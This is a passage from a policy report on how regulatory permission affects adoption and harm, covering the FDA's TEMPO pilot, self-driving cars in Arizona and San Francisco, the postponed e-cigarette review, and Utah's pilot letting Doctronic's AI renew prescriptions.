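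There is little evidence yet on whether people are using these products sooner. A company can rely on the guidance without applying to the FDA, so the agency has no list of newly released products like its list of authorized AI devices. Insurance claims will not help much in tracking the use of watches that people buy themselves. To measure the effect, researchers would need launch dates and sales for products just inside and just outside the new limits, before and after January 2026.

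### Permission with payment attached

The FDA's other change in 2026, the TEMPO pilot, is easier to track. It lets selected companies offer digital health devices to some Medicare patients before the FDA has authorized them for that use. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* explains that the agency may choose not to enforce requirements for premarket authorization and some of its rules on informed consent and ethics review. The devices must not present a potential for serious risk and must address one of a set of common conditions, such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain or depression.

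Unlike the antibody test policy, TEMPO lets the FDA choose the companies. The agency plans to choose up to about ten in each of four clinical areas, after considering each device's likely benefits and risks. Participants must collect and report patient data, and the FDA expects them to apply for proper authorization later. Even so, the agency says it has not yet evaluated the devices' effectiveness for the uses in the pilot.

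The TEMPO pilot applies only to care under ACCESS, a Medicare program that makes recurring payments for managing a patient's condition and rewards measurable improvements in health. A company can therefore get permission and income together, and use the pilot to gather the evidence it needs for authorization.

The pilot did not start especially fast. The FDA began accepting statements of interest on January 2, 2026, and named the first participant, the glucose monitor company Dexcom, on July 22. The FDA says the first group of ACCESS participants also started in July, so choosing Dexcom earlier might not have brought its device to Medicare patients any sooner. By late August the pilot had four participants, according to MedTech Dive. The other three were Cadence, which makes a tool for managing high blood pressure, and two mental health companies, Limbic and SonderMind.

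Limbic's AI voice agent gives cognitive behavioral therapy, a common talking treatment, by telephone to people with anxiety or depression, and a clinician oversees the treatment. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, the pilot offers the company a way to reach 34 million Medicare beneficiaries. Far fewer will be able to use the service, because patients must have clinically significant depression or anxiety, take part in ACCESS and speak English. Several conditions also rule patients out.

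Permission probably speeds things up for Limbic. As of November 2025, the FDA had not authorized any device that used generative AI for a mental health condition. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper asking how it should assess and monitor generative AI devices. Limbic can begin treating Medicare patients while officials are still deciding what evidence to require from products like it. Utah similarly let the company Doctronic renew prescriptions with AI under a state agreement.

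The four companies selected for the pilot may soon treat many thousands of patients or very few. If the numbers grow quickly, researchers will have to separate the effect of the FDA's permission from that of Medicare's payments. They could compare the pilot's devices with authorized devices in ACCESS, which receive the same payments but don't need the FDA's special treatment. If the authorized devices spread just as fast, payment probably matters a great deal. Researchers could also estimate how many months TEMPO saved the unauthorized devices from how long similar products usually take to get authorization.

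### When permission is the obstacle

A legal rule is only one of several obstacles that can keep a product from patients. Suppose 200 clinics want to use an AI screening tool, insurers will pay for it at 50 of them, and 30 of those 50 have the staff to run it. Permission raises the number of clinics using the tool from 0 to 30. If insurers then agree to pay at all 200, and the same proportion have enough staff, the number rises to 120. No clinic could use the tool without permission, but a more lenient regulator could not have raised the number above 30 while insurance coverage and staffing stayed the same.

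The antibody tests faced almost none of these other obstacles. Manufacturers could make them quickly, officials and patients were eager to buy them, and buyers did not need to reorganize a hospital to use them. Removing the need for review therefore had a large and immediate effect. Demand for hydroxychloroquine was also strong, but doctors did not need new permission to prescribe it. Many AI devices have the FDA's permission but still face the other obstacles.

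Permission speeds adoption the most when people want a product badly enough to buy it without waiting for good evidence, and bad products can then sell as quickly as good ones. Early release is safer when hospitals will examine a product carefully for a year, but it also achieves less. The antibody tests are only one case, from an emergency, and a product can be in demand because it works. But strong demand is a good reason for a regulator to set up independent testing before it allows sales.

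## What happened when self-driving cars and e-cigarettes were allowed before safety rules were ready?

People were harmed after regulators allowed self-driving cars and e-cigarettes, but the best-known permission signals came after the risky activity had begun. Uber was already testing cars in Arizona when the governor publicly welcomed it. Cruise was already running driverless cars across San Francisco when California expanded its permit, and e-cigarettes were already widely sold in American shops when the FDA postponed its review of them. The signals could still have added to the harm by attracting companies, money or customers.

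### Uber in Arizona

In August 2015, Governor Doug Ducey signed an executive order allowing self-driving cars on Arizona's public roads. The order required only that someone, inside or outside the car, direct its movement if necessary. Companies did not have to apply to test their cars or explain how they would keep the tests safe, according to the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

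Uber began testing on Arizona's roads in August 2016, according to emails reported by ABC15. The governor's office denied that the tests were secret. In December, Uber started testing in San Francisco without the permit California required. California revoked the cars' registrations but offered Uber the permit that about 20 other companies had, The Drive reported. Uber instead trucked the cars to Arizona, telling Fortune (2016) that it was "excited to have the support of Governor Ducey". Ducey welcomed them with "open arms and wide open roads", in a statement quoted by KALW (2018).

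On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and did not predict her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the human operator to step in. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg.

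The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and said Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking during tests, cut the operators in each car from two to one, and rarely monitored them. The NTSB also said it was a factor that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transportation department had not overseen testing well enough.

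Uber could probably have run the same tests in Arizona without Ducey's order. In its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016), the state's transportation department said that "nothing in state law prevents testing autonomous vehicles". The governor's welcome may have helped Uber choose Arizona, but the company was already testing there and California had just stopped its cars. Uber also tested in Pittsburgh before Pennsylvania had issued guidance. If Arizona had been less welcoming, Uber might just have moved its tests, and their risk, to another state.

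The missing conditions mattered more, although some permits would not have prevented the crash. California required companies to train their operators and have them actively monitor the car. Uber had trained its operator, and the NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor.

Pennsylvania officials wrote their July 2018 guidance with the Tempe crash in mind. Companies had to explain how they would deal with inattentive operators. To test above 25 mph, they needed either a second operator or enhanced training for a single one. In Tempe, Uber had been using one operator on a road with a 45 mph limit.

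Pennsylvania's permit for testing self-driving cars was voluntary, yet all six companies testing in the state applied for it. Each had to provide more information before officials approved its application. The officials told the NTSB that companies wanted the permit because it served as a "stamp of approval". A permission signal can therefore lead companies to undergo a safety review that the law does not require.

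Fortune (2018) reported that Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, which he called "an unquestionable failure" to meet his expectations on public safety. But in November 2019, the NTSB found that other companies could still test in Arizona as Uber had. A second executive order, signed 17 days before the crash, required a written statement about basic safety and legal requirements only from companies testing with nobody in the car, and the state had no process for checking those statements. Arizona put much of that order into law in 2021, according to the transportation department's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*.

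### Cruise in San Francisco

California had more rules than Arizona, and two agencies applied them. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, needed permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which judges whether the cars can drive safely, and from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. By the summer of 2023, Cruise could offer free driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, but it could charge for them only in part of the city, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

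On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides at all hours, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). San Francisco had objected. In the last seven months of 2022, 911 callers had reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars, most of them Cruise's. Cruise cars had also blocked buses and run over a fire hose. The city wanted the CPUC to set performance measures, let fleets grow only in fixed steps, and keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours.

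The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) called these incidents concerning but set no fleet limit. The commission said its rules contained no performance thresholds and that the DMV was responsible for the cars' technical safety. It also cited Cruise's record of five collisions and no injuries under its driverless permit since June 2022. The city calculated that Cruise's injury crash rate was much higher than human drivers' rate, but the CPUC replied that 790,000 miles was too little data for the comparison.

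That was a fair criticism, but it also applies to the good record the CPUC cited. According to figures Waymo published later, human drivers in San Francisco have 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.3 on average over 790,000 miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have almost a three-in-four chance of causing no serious injuries over that distance. Commissioner John Reynolds acknowledged the problem in a CPUC press release, saying "we do not yet have the data" to judge the cars against human drivers.

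On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

Cruise's written report to the U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) left out the dragging. In a video call the morning after the crash, employees tried to show officials footage of it, but that part did not play. They sent NHTSA a copy of the video that afternoon, but Cruise did not correct the written account, even in another report ten days after the crash, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

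On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cited unsafe vehicles and Cruise's misrepresentation of safety information. According to the business reporter Michelle Chapman (2024), Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for the false report.

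The August vote probably did not put that car on the road, because Cruise could already run it without charging fares. Fares gave the company a reason to run more cars, and many people wanted rides. Waymo had a waiting list of more than 100,000 people, according to Transport Topics. But eight days after the vote, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet following a collision with a fire truck, so the vote had little time to increase the number of Cruise cars before October.

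The fleet limit that San Francisco wanted would have made such a crash less likely, but it would not have changed what the car did after the impact. The city had complained mostly about cars that stopped and blocked the road, but this one dragged a woman while trying to get out of the way. To catch the fault in advance, regulators would have needed to test what the car did after hitting someone. Cruise's false report was a different kind of failure because it broke an existing law that required accurate reporting.

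### Robotaxi safety by 2026

Waymo received the same permission as Cruise on the same day, and its driverless cars have since had far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) examines crashes from 2021 to 2024 in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin.

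The researchers first had to make the crash counts comparable, because self-driving car companies report even minor scrapes to NHTSA, while human drivers often do not report crashes at all. They removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, which left 736 crashes. After reading the reports, they judged that an ordinary person would have reported only 22 percent of these crashes to the police.

Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 percent fewer than the roughly 200 expected at the human rate. They also had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The overall crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but Waymo had driven few miles there.

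The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the research. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during those years, so the results do not show how safe the cars are there. The cars also often drive empty, so fewer people are inside to be injured.

More recent figures from Waymo cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of 58). Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93 percent less common, so empty cars are unlikely to be the only reason the injury figures are low.

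Waymo chose the methods and has an interest in the result. It raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for unreported crashes, and it adjusts for the danger of the streets where its cars drive. Both adjustments are reasonable, and the IIHS also found a large safety advantage for Waymo using its own method.

These results weaken the case for a general delay. Waymo has driven 92 million driverless miles in Phoenix, more than anywhere else, under Arizona's light rules. By its own figures, human drivers would have had about 128 more injury crashes over the same distance. Not all of those miles replaced human driving, so the number of crashes avoided was probably smaller. Still, a ban on driverless cars after Herzberg's death would likely have meant more injuries in Phoenix.

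Uber and Waymo drove under the same lenient policy with very different results, so Waymo's record does not show that Arizona was right to ask for so little evidence, or that other companies' cars are equally safe. Cruise accounted for 50 of the crashes that people would probably have reported to the police, but the IIHS could not calculate its crash rate because only Waymo publishes its mileage. Regulators could fix this by making mileage reports a condition of every permit. The IIHS warns that current federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

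By mid-2026, Waymo's service also covered Atlanta, and Tesla was testing driverless cars. California still requires permits, and a separate federal rule limits how many of a manufacturer's vehicles can be exempt from standard safety rules.

### E-cigarettes and the postponed review

The FDA gave the whole e-cigarette industry permission to keep selling unreviewed products. A 2009 law requires companies to get FDA authorization before selling a new tobacco product. The agency must weigh the benefits for smokers who might switch against the harm to people, especially teenagers, who might start using nicotine. When the FDA began applying this law to e-cigarettes in August 2016, thousands of products were already on sale. It used enforcement discretion to let companies keep selling them if they applied by August 2018, and then for up to another year while officials reviewed the applications.

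In August 2017, the FDA postponed the deadline to August 2022 and removed the one-year limit. Commissioner Scott Gottlieb planned to reduce the nicotine in ordinary cigarettes and wanted smokers to have less harmful alternatives. This was a reasonable aim. In a randomized trial of 886 smokers in England, published in 2019, Peter Hajek and colleagues found that 18 percent of those given e-cigarettes had quit smoking a year later, compared with 10 percent of those given products such as nicotine patches and gum.

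Teenage use rose sharply after the postponement. The table shows the percentage of US students who had used an e-cigarette in the past 30 days, according to the government's National Youth Tobacco Survey. Schools usually carry out the survey in the first half of the year.

| Year | High school | Middle school | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 16.0% | 5.3% | Juul goes on sale in June |
| 2016 | 11.3% | 4.3% | FDA authority begins in August |
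| 2017 | 11.7% | 3.3% | FDA postpones the deadline in August |
| 2018 | 20.8% | 4.9% | Original application deadline in August |
| 2019 | 27.5% | 10.5% | Court rules against the postponement in May |
| 2020 | 19.6% | 4.7% | New application deadline in September |
| 2024 | 7.8% | 3.5% | |

Under the original schedule, the same e-cigarettes could still have been on sale when students answered the 2018 survey, so the timing is weaker evidence against the postponement than it seems. Companies that applied on time could also have kept selling through the 2019 survey, and Juul, the market leader, had strong reason to apply. Enforcing the old deadline would have removed some smaller brands in August 2018, but it probably would not have removed Juul until a year later, if at all.

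The postponement may have indirectly increased teenage use. A company about to apply has a reason to keep its product away from teenagers, because the FDA will consider how many of them use it. Giving companies five years to apply weakened that incentive. It also made the business safer for investors such as the cigarette company Altria, which paid $12.8 billion for 35 percent of Juul in December 2018. Nobody has shown how much either effect added to teenage use.

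Juul's device is a more direct explanation. It was small and easy to hide, came in sweet flavors, and delivered a lot of nicotine without a harsh taste. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Juul's sales grew from 2.2 million devices in 2016 to 16.2 million in 2017. Much of this growth therefore came before the postponement could have had any effect.

Comparing countries also suggests that other rules mattered. David Hammond and colleagues surveyed people aged 16 to 19 in 2017 and 2018. The share who had vaped in the past 30 days rose from 11.1 to 16.2 percent in the United States and from 8.4 to 14.6 percent in Canada, but barely changed in England, from 8.7 to 8.9 percent. The FDA does not regulate Canada, but Canada legalized nicotine e-cigarettes in May 2018. England limited advertising and capped nicotine liquids at about a third of the strength of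 Juul's standard American product. These limits may have helped, but they did not stop vaping among British teenagers from rising a few years later, when cheap disposable devices became popular.

In 2017, the FDA gave nearly all existing e-cigarettes the same extension, including those that appealed most to teenagers. It could have attached similar conditions to the extension, such as letting products stay on sale only if they had no sweet flavors, contained less nicotine, and came from sellers who checked customers' ages.

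The American Academy of Pediatrics and other health groups sued the FDA over the postponement, and in May 2019 Judge Paul Grimm of the federal district court in Maryland ruled it unlawful. The FDA had argued that it was only using its enforcement discretion, which courts rarely review. Grimm held that the agency had in effect suspended a legal requirement for an entire industry without the public notice and comment that such a rule needs. He later gave companies ten months to apply, and the court extended that deadline to September 2020 because of the pandemic.

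Teenage use had already fallen by early 2020, before that deadline. Juul had withdrawn its sweet flavors, Congress had raised the minimum age for buying tobacco products to 21, and an outbreak of lung injuries, mostly linked to cannabis vaping products, had frightened many users. The ruling may have pressured companies, but it was only one of several changes within a year.

The FDA authorized its first e-cigarette in October 2021 and rejected applications for most others, which led to litigation that reached the Supreme Court. The agency rejected Juul's application in 2022, then authorized the company's tobacco and menthol products in July 2025. An earlier review might therefore have left Juul on the market, but without fruit and dessert flavors and with limits on its advertising.

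## What has Utah's permission for AI prescription renewals shown so far?

In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI system take part in renewing prescriptions. The early data suggest that the AI usually agrees with physicians who work for its developer, Doctronic, but do not show how patients fared afterward. Utah allowed the service before it had data on renewals but required a physician to approve each renewal at first, so patients have faced less risk than many headlines implied.

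Doctronic is a New York startup with a free health chatbot and a network of physicians who see patients by video. It charges patients $4 for a renewal, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an account of the pilot by the law firm Dinsmore.

### What Utah agreed to

Officials and the company signed the contract in October 2025, although the published copy, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), is still labeled a draft. It is a regulatory mitigation agreement, the type of contract Utah uses to waive or soften specific state rules for an AI company for a limited time. The Office, which runs the state's AI sandbox, signed it, as did the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses health workers.

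The Division promised not to enforce state rules on unlawful conduct, including the ban on practicing without a license, when Doctronic's AI authorizes a renewal. The contract also waives some telehealth requirements for the AI, such as keeping medical records and making them available to patients. The Division will not discipline a Doctronic physician who is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. A pharmacist will therefore see a licensed physician's name on every order, but in later phases that physician may not have looked at the case before the order went out.

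To get a renewal, a patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a national pharmacy database, and the chatbot asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

The contract lists about 190 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, birth control pills and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances and injections.

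Physician review shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician had to approve each renewal before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians would review every renewal afterward. After that, they would check a monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent. The state later lengthened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance to the second phase. The contract sorts its drugs into at least nine classes. If those are the groups, physicians must approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list reaches the second phase.

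It is unclear how many cases will be reviewed in the second phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will sample 10 percent of them. However, the published contract requires a review of every case, and the Office does not mention a reduction in its list of changes.

Doctronic must report every month on how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints or patient harm it knows about. Either the Office or the company can end the agreement "at any time, and for any reason". The first term ran until October 2026, and on December 1 Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) still described the pilot as running under such an agreement.

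### How officials and the press described it

Under the contract, the relief "does not constitute an endorsement or approval from the State of Utah". Doctronic needs the Office's written consent to mention in any advertising that it is a party to the contract.

State officials were less restrained in the Utah Department of Commerce's news release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). They called the pilot "the first state-approved program in the country" of its kind and said Doctronic would be "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills". They also promised to evaluate its safety rigorously. The release did not put Doctronic in breach of the advertising clause, but a ban on advertising achieves little if the regulator publicizes the product itself.

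Reporters then simplified the story further. Deseret News (2026) reported that the Office had "approved" the service and that, according to Doctronic, its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99 percent of the time. That figure came from a company study of urgent care visits, not renewals. Medical Economics (2026) wrote that the AI could approve some renewals "without a physician signing off". In July, the headline of *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) also said that the AI was renewing prescriptions without a doctor. When each of these two articles appeared, a physician had to approve every renewal. Both described the last phase as if it had already begun, which could frighten readers as easily as reassure them.

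A Utah public radio site's summary of Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) implies that Utah officials waived both state and federal requirements. A state cannot waive federal law, and the contract still requires Doctronic to obey all of it.

Patients get more accurate information. Before the chatbot discusses a renewal, Doctronic must identify itself, say that the patient is talking to an AI, explain how it will use the patient's data, and give contact details for complaints to the state. But it does not have to say that nobody has measured how often the AI renews a drug it should not. That would be the most useful thing to tell patients, because in the drug experiments described earlier, statements about missing evidence did the most to correct people's beliefs.

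The contract also "does not waive or modify any legal remedies" of people the AI harms. But Doctronic's public terms of service, which patients accept, said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found these terms four months after the launch and proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). It now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must have malpractice insurance or insure themselves.

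### The first results

In May 2026, Utah published data from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91 percent of them. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two agreed with the AI in 97 percent of cases.

In the other 28 percent of cases, the AI did not recommend renewal and passed the case to a physician, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Physicians thought this was right 69 percent of the time and overly cautious 31 percent.

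In every 100 requests, the AI recommended about 72 renewals, about 2 of which no physician supported. It also failed to recommend renewal in up to 9 cases where a physician would have renewed. Too much caution is the safer mistake, but it makes the service less useful. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would change the system the physicians tested, so the 91 percent figure might no longer apply.

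The 97 percent figure is flattering because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had not agreed, so the second review could raise the score but never lower it. If both physicians had needed to approve each renewal, the figure could not have been higher than 91 percent.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases. If there were 250 requests, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals, and the true rate of agreement at first review could plausibly be between 86 and 94 percent.

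The physician reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation for the medical licensing board. This is better evidence for the AI than the 91 percent alone, because even an excellent physician would not have agreed with every reviewer.

The bigger weakness is that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and judged cases mainly on the information the AI had collected. If a patient taking a blood thinner had developed a stomach ulcer but mentioned no symptoms, the AI might recommend renewal, and the physician, reading the same answers, might agree. The case would count as a success even if the patient later had a serious bleed.

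About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had heard of no serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public, according to its web page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases of disagreement as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but officials thought these were unlikely to harm typical users. The Office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

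These early reports could easily miss a rare danger. If one recommendation in every 1,000 were dangerous, a batch of 250 would have a 78 percent chance of containing none. In the third phase, 10,000 renewals a month would include about 10 dangerous ones, and a sample of 5 to 10 percent would on average contain one or fewer of them. The state would depend on patients, pharmacists and the company to notice and report the rest.

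### The medical board's call for a halt

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They said they learned of it only after it launched. They also argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because a physician has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and decide whether the treatment still works. Without these checks, patients may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

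The letter is dated April, although some reports, including the Associated Press story *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), give the date as March. Zach Boyd, the director of the Office, had discussed the pilot with the board at a March meeting, which may explain the confusion.

The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the board's role was advisory, and that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal. The physician's approval is a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it does not answer the board's concern about the later phases, because the pilot is designed to remove that approval.

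Other groups supported the board. In May, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) endorsed the call for suspension, and in June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

The state continued the pilot with changes. In its May memorandum, the Office considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full medical record, which can include recent laboratory results and notes from hospital visits. It conceded that this information matters most for long-term illnesses, which the pilot covers. But it recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and ask those who decline why. A strict requirement would exclude many people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22 percent of Utah adults by one estimate.

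The Office also argued that full records would add little safety because the list already excluded the drugs for which they mattered most. Its own memorandum weakens this argument, because in it the Office proposed requiring current laboratory results for three listed drugs that prevent blood clots (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel) and a blood test for people taking chlorthalidone, a listed diuretic. The Office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills.

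The board and the Office now have a joint working group that discusses new proposals, and the Office has started an independent review of Doctronic's data. Both are improvements, but the state could have arranged them before the launch.

### The FDA's position

Doctronic may also need permission from the FDA, which regulates software that directly affects medical care. The company's executives consider its AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Some experts told Perrone they think Doctronic's AI falls under the FDA's authority. The executives would not say whether they had asked the agency for permission.

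An FDA spokesperson told Perrone that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots but was "committed to encouraging medical innovation". Perrone reports that the FDA plans to take a hands-off approach, at least under the current administration. This is a very weak permission signal. The FDA has published terms under which it may choose not to enforce its rules for companies in the TEMPO pilot, but Doctronic's agreement is with Utah, which cannot bind the FDA. A later commissioner could decide that the product has needed authorization all along.

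### More pilots, with stricter terms

Utah expanded the program in October 2026. Three new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). They cover prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and the state also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The Office also signed contracts with two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health (Utah News Dispatch, 2026, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*).

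The acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because the AI can issue first prescriptions (Lund, 2026, *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*). The company, Nolla Health, may treat only adults with milder acne and prescribe only drugs applied to the skin, so a mistake is less likely to be serious than one with a blood thinner.

Another company, Legion Health, has permission to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs for stable patients. Its system must refer a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or signs of mania, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

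| Company | Review before prescriptions go out | Agreement needed to advance | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | One physician; now 250 prescriptions per drug group | No figure in the contract | All renewals for 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health | One physician; 250 requests | Over 98% | 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement, then monthly samples |
| Nolla Health | Two independent physicians; hundreds of cases | At least 95%, and no missed safety stops | Weekly reviews, then at least 10% a month |

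Doctronic's 91 percent would have been too low to advance under either of the other agreements, and its 97 percent would have been too low under Legion's. But if physicians agree with each other only about 91 percent of the time, even a very good system might not meet a 98 percent threshold unless it handled only the easiest cases.

Permission has not yet led to rapid use. Doctronic was still in its first phase seven months after the partnership began, according to Fierce Healthcare. Legion had not started by December 2, when *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company planned to begin before the end of the year. Legion's $17 million fits the earlier finding that sandbox firms raise money before they have many customers, although investors may have had other reasons to back the company. More companies want to take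 part, and the Office told the medical board that it had about 40 new proposals to evaluate.

### The draft law of November 2026

On November 24, the Office posted a draft law on clinical AI for the Legislature's 2027 session. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft sorts systems into three classes. An assistive system makes suggestions, and a clinician decides. A directive system acts under a written protocol before a clinician reviews the case. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without "meaningful review".

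A review is meaningful only if a clinician evaluates each patient's result before the patient receives it and can change or reject it. Checking only a sample, or checking afterward, does not count. By this definition, Doctronic's second and third phases would have no meaningful review. Even the first phase could fall short of it if physicians had too many cases to judge each one properly.

The draft would allow systems that act before a clinician reviews the case to operate only under a regulatory mitigation agreement, which would keep them in the sandbox. Agreements currently last 12 months, and the Office can grant up to two one-year extensions. If that limit stayed in place, after three years Doctronic would have to go back to having a physician approve every renewal, unless the Legislature created another route.

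The draft would also treat whoever controls such a system as a health care provider, so an injured patient could sue them for malpractice. No agreement could waive that liability. The Office describes the text as "not set in stone".

### Did permission come before the evidence?

In its application, Doctronic relied on a study of 500 urgent care video visits, in which its AI's main diagnosis matched the physician's in 81 percent of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. Urgent care patients usually have a new complaint, whereas a renewal requires judging whether an existing treatment still suits someone whose health may have changed. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

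Doctronic could probably have collected much of that data without special permission. In the first phase, the AI gathers information and makes a recommendation, and a licensed physician decides. A telehealth company could do something similar under ordinary rules, or test the AI on old renewal requests. Utah needs to waive its rules only once the AI starts sending prescriptions before a physician has seen them. The state could have waited for the first results and then decided whether to sign.

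There is still a good case for learning through a supervised pilot. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, argues that the pilot responds to real problems, since many patients struggle to reach or pay for a physician, and many long-term prescriptions change little. Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, belongs to the advisory group that helps Utah assess such projects. Omaar, in *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare*, similarly argues that avoiding AI does not make it safe.

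Ordinary renewals are not always careful either. The Office points out that a clinician covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little review of each patient. In Utah, a pharmacist can already give some patients a 30-day emergency refill without asking the prescriber. A patient who cannot get a renewal may stop taking a drug that prevents strokes, so an AI that makes some mistakes could still leave patients better off. Tests on old requests would not show whether the AI helps people keep taking their medicine.

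In Gans's model, early use is most worthwhile when people can stop it and when it reveals whether the technology is harmful. Utah can end the pilot at any time, but it is less prepared to detect harm because it relies mainly on the company's reports and on complaints. The Office acknowledged in May that nobody could yet describe the safety of AI renewals with confidence, partly because the people who choose the service may differ from other patients. They might be healthier than average, or they might have avoided doctors for years.

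A randomized comparison would deal with that problem. When a group of drugs is ready for the second phase, Utah could ask eligible patients to volunteer, then randomly assign half to have their prescriptions renewed immediately by the AI and half to have them renewed only after a physician approved. Researchers could then compare missed doses, emergency visits and hospital stays between the two groups. They would need many thousands of patients to detect rare injuries, but far fewer to learn whether the AI helps people get their medicine on time.

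## What legal protection does permission give when something goes wrong?

Most permission signals protect a company only from the agency that gave them. If the product causes harm, injured customers, state attorneys general and other federal agencies can usually still sue. Most exceptions come from statutes in which Congress has limited lawsuits. The table ranks the main forms of permission roughly from most to least protective.

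| Form of permission | The agency that gave it | Other regulators and states | Injured people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medical product under a federal immunity declaration | Can revoke its authorization | States cannot impose conflicting requirements | Can sue only for willful misconduct |
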